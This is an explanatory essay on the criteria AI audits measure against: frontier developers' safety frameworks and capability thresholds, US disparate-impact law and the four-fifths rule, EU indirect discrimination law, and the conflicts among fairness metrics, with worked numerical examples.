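# What AI audits measure against: nondiscrimination law and developers' own capability thresholds

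## What an audit criterion is

An audit is an independent check of something against a standard. Accountants audit company accounts, safety inspectors audit factories, and certifying bodies audit sellers of fair-trade goods. Over the past decade or so, researchers, journalists, regulators and private firms have also begun to audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines AI auditing as the systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against criteria set in advance.

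Bias audits examine systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Auditors take most of their criteria from civil-rights law, which protects groups of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, that employers, lenders and others may not use against them. A newer kind of audit examines frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These audits address the concern that a model might help someone build a weapon or break into critical computer systems. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy that describes levels of dangerous ability (capability thresholds) and the stronger safeguards the company says a model needs once it reaches them. These auditors mostly work from the frameworks.

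In either kind of audit the verdict means no more than the criterion behind it.

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging from it how far the audit criteria are met. The criteria are the requirements used as the reference. Evidence is records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and that an auditor can verify. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, then weighs all the findings to reach a conclusion.

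Under these definitions, a finding counts as evidence only if there is a criterion to compare it with. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools by race, ethnicity and sex. An auditor who checks only what the law requires has no criterion for age, so even if a tool rejected nearly everyone over fifty, its rejection rates by age would not be evidence in that audit.

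An audit criterion can come from the organisation being audited. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes criteria in its auditing standards as the required or desired state of the thing under audit. Its examples include laws, regulations, and the goals and policies that the audited body's own officials have set. ISO likewise counts both statutory requirements and an organisation's own policies. Auditing a frontier developer against its own safety framework is therefore normal practice, and the difficulty is in how readers interpret the result.

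### Criteria, metrics, thresholds and procedures

An audit criterion is the rule a system is judged against, such as the rule that an employer may not use a hiring tool that disadvantages women without good reason. A metric is the quantity the auditor measures to apply the rule, such as the selection rate, the share of a group's candidates whom the tool passes. A threshold is the value of the metric at which the auditor's conclusion changes. The test procedure is the series of steps used to measure the metric. It specifies which applicants to include, what period to cover, and how to count those who withdrew. People often use "criterion" for whichever number appears in the audit report, which hides these separate decisions.

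A different choice at any of these points can reverse the verdict even if the rule stays the same. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) gives an example in its guidance on assurance work. One evaluator of customer satisfaction counts the complaints that a firm resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases within three months. The two may well reach different conclusions about the same customers.

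An audit that uses statistics has two separate thresholds, one for how large a gap matters and one for how sure the auditor must be that the gap is real. US agencies use a rule of thumb for the first, called the four-fifths rule. It is based on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 is treated as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a program that screens job applications passes 50% of men and 30% of women. The impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, which is below the threshold.

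Cen and Alur deal with this by casting an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the tool complies, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The auditor then chooses how strong the contrary evidence must be, and that choice fixes how often the audit will condemn a sound tool or clear a bad one. With 20 applicants of each sex, the screener passes 10 men and 6 women. The standard test for comparing two proportions divides the gap by its expected random variation:

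z = (0.5 − 0.3) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 1.3

Here 0.4 is the overall pass rate. Statisticians commonly want a value of about 2 before they rule out chance, so this gap is weak evidence of a real difference. With 200 applicants of each sex, the same calculation gives about 4.1, which makes chance a very poor explanation, although the impact ratio is 0.6 in both cases.

### What makes a criterion suitable

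The accounting profession has thought about this longer than anyone in AI. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants, and *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is its general standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. In such work a practitioner gathers evidence so that outside readers can place more confidence in a claim. Before accepting the job, the practitioner must establish that the criteria have five characteristics:

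- Relevance: the resulting information helps the intended users of the report to make decisions.
- Completeness: the information omits no factor that would be likely to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the information is free from bias, so far as the circumstances require.
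- Understandability: the intended users can understand the information.

The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as suitable criteria. "The model shall be safe" would fail on reliability alone, because two competent auditors could read it in opposite ways. If the criteria are unsuitable and the client cannot fix them, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Even then, the practitioner may not claim to have followed the standard.

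The five characteristics largely leave open whether a criterion is adequate, meaning that meeting it would keep the risk acceptable. One of ICAEW's examples of an informal criterion is the number of times a committee is expected to meet in a year. Auditors can check this from the minutes and will almost always agree. Yet a company could satisfy it with a committee that never decides anything. Completeness comes closest to catching this problem, but whether a criterion is complete depends on the decision that readers face. A developer's safety framework may be complete for a reader who wants to know only whether the developer kept its word, while someone deciding whether to permit the model's release would need to know much more.

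### Established criteria and criteria written for the occasion

How much a practitioner must check a criterion depends on where it came from. The IAASB uses the term "established criteria" for those prescribed by law or regulation, or issued by recognised expert bodies through a transparent due process. Practitioners may presume that established criteria are suitable if they meet the readers' needs and nothing suggests otherwise. They may not presume this of criteria that come from scholarly journals, from firms that sell them, or from groups that follow no open process.

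Criteria designed for a single engagement are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead its intended users. The IAASB considers it desirable for those users, or the client, to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. It also tells practitioners to consider who selected the criteria and how much room there is for bias in applying them. The IAASB says an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria.

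A safety framework does not fit neatly into this scheme. The developer wrote it to govern its own conduct and usually published it, so it is hardly a private standard for a single audit. But no legislature or recognised expert body issued it. Unless a law adopts it, an auditor following the IAASB's approach would have to examine its suitability from scratch and ask whether the public, as a likely reader, had any say in it.

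Legal criteria are also less external than the scheme suggests, because the audited company can end up writing part of them. Under ICAEW's test, a law is probably too vague to serve as the only criterion if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it. Management then writes a "basis of preparation" that explains how it has applied the law to its own case, and the auditor's opinion refers to both texts.

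### Turning a statute into a checklist

Lam and colleagues (2024) propose the criterion audit in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. It is an independent external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law. They define audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions, all of which the system must satisfy. They want each criterion to be clear enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. They also call for standardised, publicly accessible criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and some public disclosure of the results.

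The group then derived fourteen criteria for Local Law 144. Eight concern disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group. Such a practice can be unlawful without proof of intent. The employer or vendor must, among other things, define the tool, describe the dataset, say which outcome counts as positive, and disclose the impact ratio for every disfavoured group. Three governance criteria require a party to be accountable for disparate-impact risks, with defined duties and evidence that it carried them out. The remaining three require a risk assessment that identifies and evaluates risks of bias.

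The required definition of a positive outcome can greatly affect an audit's result. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, the screener sends 50 men and 30 women to interview, and the employer hires 10 men and 9 women. The impact ratio is 0.6 if the positive outcome is an interview and 0.9 if it is a hire. Lam and colleagues let the audited party choose the definition, require it to justify the choice, and ask the auditor to judge whether the justification holds.

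Their checklist also covers more than the statute requires, which affects how to read its results. The law explicitly requires only the disparate-impact analysis, but they added governance and risk assessment because scholarship and their own practice had persuaded them that numbers alone miss much of the harm. That is a reasonable view, but it means an employer could do everything the law demands and still fail the audit. An employer might also publish an impact ratio as low as 0.6 and pass, because none of the fourteen criteria sets a minimum. The closest one requires the significance calculations to satisfy federal guidelines on employee selection, while the ratios themselves need only be disclosed.

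The paper, written by practitioners who have carried out these audits, reports that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients, or clients from shopping for a lenient opinion.

### What "pass" means

"Pass" has several meanings for the résumé screener. An applicant passes by reaching the interview. The tool fails the four-fifths rule because the ratio of 0.6 is below 0.8, which is evidence of adverse impact but does not by itself prove a breach of the law. The employer may still pass the New York audit by measuring and disclosing the gap. Anyone who knows how many men and women applied, and how many of each got through, can redo the arithmetic.

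A frontier developer might report that its new model has not reached a threshold in its safety framework, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. This "pass" means that the company's staff, or testers they invited, looked for the ability and did not find it at the level the company had described. A weak test could miss an ability that the model has, so the result is only as reliable as the testing. If the model did reach the threshold, the company would need stronger safeguards, and it would fail by its own standard only if it went ahead without them.

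An outsider who confirms the report is doing a compliance review, which checks whether the developer did what its framework says. The reviewer can be right about that without having assessed whether the threshold is sensible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier systems. It recommends that auditors register their questions, metrics and conditions for success before they see any results, so that nobody can fit the standard to the outcome.

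### Who wrote it, how exact it is, who can contest it

The two cases differ in who wrote the criterion. In New York the city council passed the statute, a city rule filled in the definition of a bias audit, the auditors drew up their checklist, and the employer chose which outcome to count. A developer typically writes the threshold, decides how to test for it, and has its own staff judge the result.

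The criteria also differ in exactness. Accountants have a practical test for this, which is whether two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. They probably would if the criterion were a ratio of at least 0.8 and the measured ratio were 0.6, though they might disagree about which outcome the ratio should measure. A verbal description of dangerous ability leaves more to judgment.

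Contestability is the extent to which affected people can do something about a criterion. It has three levels, and the most basic is knowing what the criterion is. The IAASB requires that criteria be available to the report's intended users, but those may be only the parties to a contract, who seldom include a rejected job applicant. Safety frameworks do fairly well at this level, since anyone can read a published one.

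Disputing how someone applied the rule is harder, because it requires evidence and a person with the authority to hear the dispute. Local Law 144 helps with the evidence by requiring a public summary of each audit. The procedure Lam and colleagues recommend lets the audited company check the report for factual errors before publication but includes no equivalent step for applicants.

The last level is changing the rule itself. A developer can revise its framework on its own, and outsiders can mostly only object. Changing a legal criterion takes a legislature, a court or an agency, any of which can weaken or strengthen the rule.

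## Disparate impact: the legal test and the four-fifths rule

Bias audits in the United States take their main criterion from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The 1964 text did not expressly address neutral requirements that exclude far more of one group than another. The Supreme Court established a rule for such cases in 1971, federal agencies added a numerical threshold in 1978, and Congress wrote the Court's rule into the statute in 1991.

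### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Black employees of a North Carolina power company challenged two requirements for its better jobs, a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests. Duke Power had long segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the employees. Census figures showed that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and the company had no good evidence that either requirement predicted job performance. In passages reprinted in the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures*, the Court held that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person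 in the abstract", and that an employer's good intentions do not excuse a test that fails to do so.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had already adopted this reading. Some lawyers have never accepted it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion to the EEOC's chair, presents the critics' view that Title VII requires equal treatment, not equal outcomes. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court went further than *Griggs*. Even if a test was job-related, an employee could win by showing that another method would serve the employer without a similar racial effect.

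The Court narrowed the test in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery offered evidence that most of the cannery hands were nonwhite, while most workers in the better-paid noncannery jobs were white. The Court held that they had to identify the particular hiring practice that caused the imbalance, reasoning that employers who could lose on workforce figures alone would protect themselves by adopting racial quotas. It also held that the employer needed only to produce some evidence of a business reason, after which the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress overrode that division of the burden but kept the requirement that workers identify a particular practice.

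In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), firefighters who had done well on a promotion exam sued New Haven, Connecticut, for throwing out the results to avoid a disparate-impact suit. Sixteen of 25 white candidates had passed the exam for fire captain, against 3 of 8 Black and 3 of 8 Hispanic candidates, so the impact ratio for each minority group was 0.375/0.64, or about 0.59. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, five to four. It held that discarding results because of their racial pattern was intentional discrimination unless the city had a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case. The low ratio was enough to open such a case, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative, and it had neither.

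Six years later, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) extended the doctrine to housing law. A non-profit organisation argued that Texas allotted too many tax credits for low-income housing to Black inner-city areas and too few to white suburbs. The Court held, again by five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it limited them. A statistical disparity alone does not make a defendant liable. The plaintiff must identify a policy that causes the disparity, and the defendant must be allowed to explain the valid interest that the policy serves.

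### Who must prove what

Under the 1991 Act, a Title VII claim goes through three steps. The earlier résumé screener can illustrate them. It had 200 applicants of each sex, an impact ratio of 0.6 and a gap of about four standard errors.

A rejected woman who sues must first identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a disparate impact. The gap in the figures is large, but she must also tie it to the screener, and the employer may answer that an unusual recruiting drive brought in many women who lacked the basic qualification. If she can show that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the Act lets her challenge the whole process as one practice. A machine-learning model that weighs hundreds of features together may qualify for that treatment, though Congress wrote the provision long before such tools existed.

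The employer must then demonstrate that the screener is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Act defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both producing evidence and persuading the court, so the employer loses on this point if the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced.

If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. How good the alternative must be is disputed. When the Office of Legal Counsel quotes this part of the statute, it inserts the words "equally effective" in brackets. Those words come from Wards Cove, not the statute, and Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The Office's reading still has some support, because Wards Cove took the idea from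 a four-justice opinion of 1988, before the cut-off. The dispute matters if, for example, a vendor offers another version of its screening software that is slightly less accurate but halves the gap between men and women. A court that requires equal effectiveness would reject that version, while one that asks whether it serves the employer's legitimate needs might well accept it.

### What the Uniform Guidelines ask of employers

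The EEOC (1978) and three other federal agencies gave employers a working version of the test long before the 1991 Act, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines treat any selection procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer validates it or otherwise justifies it under federal law. Validating a procedure means showing with evidence that it measures something the job requires. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability, which fall under other statutes.

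The Uniform Guidelines cover a wide range of selection methods. The agencies' commentary, the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, lists interviews, application forms, work samples and performance reviews among the procedures they meant to cover. A résumé screener is clearly such a procedure, and the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing Title VII requirements apply to selection tools that use AI. Under the Guidelines, an employer need not validate a selection process that has no adverse impact.

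The EEOC accepts three kinds of validity study. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict or correlate with important elements of job performance. A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait that matters for success in the job. The evidence must also fit how the employer uses the scores. A study that supports a pass mark may be too weak to support ranking candidates, as software that returns an ordered list does.

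Under the Guidelines, an employer that needs a validity study should also look for alternative procedures while carrying it out. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse impact. In a lawsuit, however, the plaintiff has to find the alternative.

An auditor has to decide whether to measure the screener alone or the whole hiring process. The enforcement agencies start with the whole process, which they call the bottom line, and usually leave the separate stages alone if the final result shows no adverse impact. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Black employees of a Connecticut state agency who failed a written exam for promotion could sue over it, even though the final promotion rates favoured Black candidates. The exam was passed by 206 of 259 white candidates and 26 of 48 Black candidates, so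 the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white pass rate. The state then promoted 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%) and 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%). An employer that makes up for a biased screener at the interview stage may therefore satisfy the agencies and still face a private claim.

The commentary also limits which groups an employer has to compare. It calls for yearly determinations of adverse impact only for groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or the relevant workforce. Employers compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with each other. The agencies saw no general need to compare Black women with white men, because they thought a neutral procedure with no impact by race or by sex was unlikely to harm a combination of the two. This assumption can fail. If a tool passes 60% of white men and Black women but only 40% of white women and Black men,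 and the four groups are the same size, every comparison the agencies asked for shows equal rates of 50%.

### The four-fifths rule and its origin

The Guidelines use the four-fifths rule to decide when a difference in selection rates is big enough to matter. The EEOC and its partners said they would generally not regard a ratio above 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

In an example from the EEOC commentary, an employer hires 60% of white, 51% of Black, 48% of Hispanic and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other rates by the white rate gives impact ratios of 0.85 for Black, 0.80 for Hispanic and 0.75 for American Indian applicants. The rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indian applicants, because a ratio of exactly 0.80 meets the threshold.

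In the same commentary, the agencies say that the 80% figure is not a legal definition but a way to keep their own attention on serious discrepancies. They also say the rule does not mean that the government will tolerate up to 20% discrimination. A plaintiff can still prove discrimination by other evidence when the ratio is above 0.8.

The 80% threshold came from California. *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) attributes it to the Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, a panel of 32 professionals that the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. The commission published the result in its Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in October 1972, and federal agencies adopted the figure later in the decade. Wikipedia's *Disparate impact* gives the same account in nearly the same words, so the two are probably one source for the panel's size and role. The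 1972 guidelines are better documented, because a legal publisher reprinted them and lawyers cited that reprint in court papers. The federal agencies defended the number as practical and easy to administer, and did not claim to have derived it from the statute or from statistical theory.

### Ratios beside significance tests

The four-fifths rule can err in either direction because the ratio does not depend on the number of applicants. Suppose an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.60, well below the 0.80 threshold, but by the two-proportion calculation used earlier for the screener, the gap is only 0.9 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance. If a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, above the threshold, but the gap is about 11 standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

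The four-fifths rule flags the employer with twenty applicants and clears the one whose procedure turned away 800 more women than men.

The agencies knew this, and directly after the 80% figure their rule lists exceptions in both directions. Smaller differences may count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged applicants from one group. Larger differences may not count if they rest on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual. In one example from the EEOC commentary, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.75. Hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would have made the Black hiring rate the higher of the two, so the agencies would not infer adverse impact from these figures.

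The table sets that case beside several others. The third row is also the commentary's own.

| Group with the higher rate | Other group | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors | Four-fifths rule | Two-standard-error test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 | flags | clears |
| 16 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.5 | flags | clears |
| 48 of 80 | 12 of 40 | 0.50 | 3.1 | flags | flags |
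| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | 11 | clears | flags |
| 500,000 of 1,000,000 | 498,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.996 | 2.8 | clears | flags |

The last row shows why statistical significance alone is not enough. A hiring platform that processes two million applications will produce statistically significant differences too small for any applicant to notice, which is why the agencies also ask for practical significance. In small samples, tests often miss real differences. If a tool truly passes 50% of men and 30% of women, an audit of 20 applicants of each sex will find a significant gap only about one time in four. The agencies gave this weakness as their reason for relying mainly on the ratio.

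Courts have nonetheless leaned towards significance tests. In two 1977 decisions, on jury selection and teacher hiring, the Supreme Court said that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that it was due to chance. Lower courts have since used that threshold as a benchmark.

A statistical test does not settle which population to use for comparison. *Hazelwood School District v. United States* concerned intentional discrimination, but the same arithmetic applies to disparate impact. Over two years, a suburban district near St Louis hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the area's teachers with the city included and 5.7% without it. The shortfall is more than six standard deviations using the first figure and less than two using the second.

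The benchmark also does not specify which statistical test to use. Suppose a tool passes 10 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women. A chi-squared test, the usual approximation, puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at about 4.7%, just under the customary 5% limit. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes one by one, puts it at about 9.6%. Both methods are respectable, so an auditor could report the gap as significant or not significant depending on which test the software ran.

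### What audit tools lose by coding the ratio as the law

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to a habit among computer scientists of using the legal term for the ratio. The term can mean a body of law, or a finding by a court or regulator that someone has broken that law. Since a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, it has also been the name of a formula. The formula declares that a dataset "has disparate impact" if

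Pr(C = yes | X = 0) / Pr(C = yes | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

where C is the decision, X = 1 marks the majority group and X = 0 marks everyone else.

To make their argument, they list the changes needed to turn the federal text into this formula. The agencies said they would generally regard a low ratio as evidence of disparate impact, whereas the formula defines disparate impact as a low ratio. The agencies were writing about employment, but programmers apply the formula to any yes-or-no decision. The federal text compares every group with whichever group does best, while the formula combines minorities into one group and compares it with the majority.

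The choice of comparison group can change the result. Suppose a screener passes 60% of Asian applicants, 40% of white applicants and 34% of Black applicants, and white applicants are the majority. Compared with the majority's rate, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold. Compared with the highest rate, as the Guidelines require, the ratio is 0.57 for Black applicants and 0.67 for white applicants, both below the threshold. Merging groups can also hide a disparity. If 100 American Indian, 400 Hispanic and 500 Black people applied in the agencies' example of four hiring rates, the three groups together would have a hiring rate of 49.2%, or 0.82 of the white rate, and the finding of adverse impact on American Indians would disappear.

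Watkins and colleagues also point out that the result depends on which outcome the analyst calls positive. The agencies addressed this problem with a hypothetical ban on hiring people with arrest records, which excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded. The agencies said they would find adverse impact there, even though the ratio is above four-fifths.

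By early 2022, several popular toolkits had built the four-fifths rule into their software. The documentation for Aequitas, an open-source bias audit kit, said an audit would "pass" if a group's figure was between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. It applied this range to selection rates and to other measures, such as false positive rates. Audit-AI, from the hiring-technology firm pymetrics, described the 0.80 ratio as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforced. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold and warned about carrying measures from one setting to another. Even so, the three researchers found a data scientist who saw no threshold in Fairlearn and so took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit.

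An audit tool that reports "pass" at 0.8 leaves out most of what a court would examine. It runs no significance test and ignores the agencies' exceptions for small or unusual applicant pools. It cannot establish whether the selection practice caused the gap, whether the job justifies the practice, or whether a fairer method exists. Engineers who treat the ratio as a target may also break the law, for example by raising women's scores until it reaches 0.8. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex.

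Watkins and colleagues go too far in calling the four-fifths rule irrelevant to a legal finding. They set aside its use by regulators to concentrate on the courts, but most employers deal with regulators first. According to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), the EEOC and the Labor Department's contractor-compliance office relied on the Guidelines as their principal enforcement scheme and used them to obtain large settlements. The Supreme Court also cited the 80% standard in *Ricci* when it explained why New Haven faced a plausible claim.

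*Ricci* shows that a low ratio is not sufficient for liability. *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about drug tests on police officers' hair, shows that it is not necessary either. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, against just under 0.3% of white ones, so the ratio of their pass rates was about 0.99. A federal appeals court still held that the officers had proved a disparate impact, because the difference was statistically significant, and sent the case back for the later steps of the legal test.

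### Indirect discrimination in European Union law

European Union law treats similar cases as indirect discrimination and has no equivalent of the 80% figure. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a rule or practice that looks neutral is indirect discrimination if it "would put" people of one racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage" compared with others. The organisation is not liable if it has a legitimate aim and its means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. Later directives use the same test for sex, and for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work.

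Because of the words "would put", a claimant can argue from the nature of a rule without statistics on its results. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had fixed its meters six or seven metres up in a district where most residents were Roma, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice explained that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or especially marked, as long as the practice particularly disadvantages people of one ethnic origin.

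Statistics still decide many cases, and in those cases judges apply no fixed threshold. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. When the government introduced the rule, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The Court of Justice doubted that this gap alone was large enough under the sex-equality law of the time, but said a smaller disparity might suffice if it persisted over a long period. The House of Lords then found, by a majority, that the gap had lasted long enough to count, and that the government had justified the rule.

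The two systems also assign the burden of proof differently. Once a claimant in Europe has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that its method was necessary, which includes showing that no less harmful method would do the job, whereas an American plaintiff has to find that alternative. A European audit involves more argument and less calculation. A vendor that sells the same screener in both markets cannot rely on an American impact ratio to prove compliance in Europe.

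### How far the doctrine is a fixed criterion

In the United States, the statute settles the order of the steps and who bears the burden at each. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026), which describes the federal government's recent retreat from the doctrine, stresses that an agency cannot repeal these rules. The Guidelines are easier to remove. In October 2026, the EEOC sent a rule withdrawing their interpretive parts to the White House for review, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

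The statute doesn't say how large a disparity must be to count as disparate impact. If the Guidelines are rescinded, the 80% figure will lose its main federal basis for private employers. Judges would continue to weigh statistical significance, the practical size of the disparity and the choice of comparison group case by case.

The meaning of business necessity is even less settled. In Griggs the Court referred both to necessity and to a mere relationship to job performance, which is easier to prove. In 1977 it said that a practice must be necessary to safe and efficient job performance. Wards Cove relaxed this, requiring only that a practice serve the employer's legitimate goals in a significant way. In 1991 Congress wanted to return to the earlier decisions, but it left the phrase undefined and restricted which congressional statements courts could consult about its meaning. The Office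 of Legal Counsel now interprets it as requiring only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful", and presumes that aptitude tests and background checks qualify.

One lawsuit shows how much the interpretation of the legal standard matters. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run a mile and a half in twelve minutes. Almost 60% of male applicants and about 12% of female applicants passed, an impact ratio of about 0.2. In 1999 a federal appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had not asked whether the cut-off reflected the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. In 2002 the same court upheld the requirement, with the impact ratio unchanged, after further evidence that people who passed the run did much better on the physical tasks of policing.

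An auditor working from Title VII can check which practice the employer used, which groups it compared, how large and reliable the gap was, and whether anyone did a validity study. To say whether the employer broke the law, the auditor has to predict how a judge would weigh those facts, and two competent auditors with the same file could reasonably disagree.

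## Fairness metrics and why auditors must choose among them

The impact ratio compares how often a procedure selects people from each group, regardless of whether its decisions were correct. Computer scientists have proposed many other fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare a model's outcomes or errors across groups. Most need a record of what happened afterwards, such as which borrowers repaid their loans. An auditor who has that record can pass or fail the same tool, depending on the formula chosen.

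### Four metrics and the complaints behind them

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines four common metrics for a tool that flags defendants it predicts will reoffend. Ŷ = 1 means the tool flags a person, Y = 1 means the person reoffends, and G is the person's group, a or b.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds if the tool flags the same share of each group:

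Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity addresses the complaint that a tool singles out one group more often than another. The four-fifths rule is a looser version because it lets the ratio of the two groups' selection rates fall to 0.8.

Equalized odds, which Chouldechova calls error rate balance, holds if the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

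With y = 0, the formula compares false-positive rates (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. With y = 1, it compares the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches, which is one minus the false-negative rate (FNR). The complaint here comes from someone who would not have reoffended but was more likely to be wrongly flagged than a similar person in the other group.

Predictive parity holds if a flag is right equally often in both groups:

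Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV). If 80% of the people flagged in group a reoffend but only 60% of those flagged in group b do, members of group b can complain that the tool flags them on weaker grounds.

Calibration applies the same idea to every score S, on both sides of the cut-off:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

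If a risk score is not calibrated across groups, a judge who sees a score of 7 would have to read it differently for Black and white defendants. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long used calibration as a standard, and call a test that meets it free from predictive bias. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, for example if most flagged people in group a have the top score while most of those in group b are just over the cut-off.

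### Why a tool cannot satisfy them all

These metrics conflict whenever the groups differ in their base rate p, the share of people who actually reoffend. In a group of n people, np reoffend and the tool catches np(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the n(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

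FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false-negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, a tool that predicts reoffending might have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 25%. In group A, 500 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 400 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the other 500, a false-positive rate of 20%. In group B, 250 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 200 of them and wrongly flags 50 of the other 750, a false-positive rate of about 7%.

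| Measure | Group a | Group b | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 25% | no |
| Share flagged (demographic parity) | 50% | 25% | no |
| Flags that are right (predictive parity) | 80% | 80% | yes |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% | yes |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% | no |

The tool passes on predictive parity and fails on equalized odds and demographic parity. Adjusting it to remove one disparity creates another. If the false-positive rate in group b rose to 20%, both error rates would match group a's, but only 57% of flags in group b would be correct. If the tool kept its PPV at 80% and cut the false-positive rate in group a to 6.7%, it would miss 73% of that group's reoffenders. Achieving demographic parity by flagging half of group b would produce at least 250 wrong flags, because only 250 people in it reoffend.

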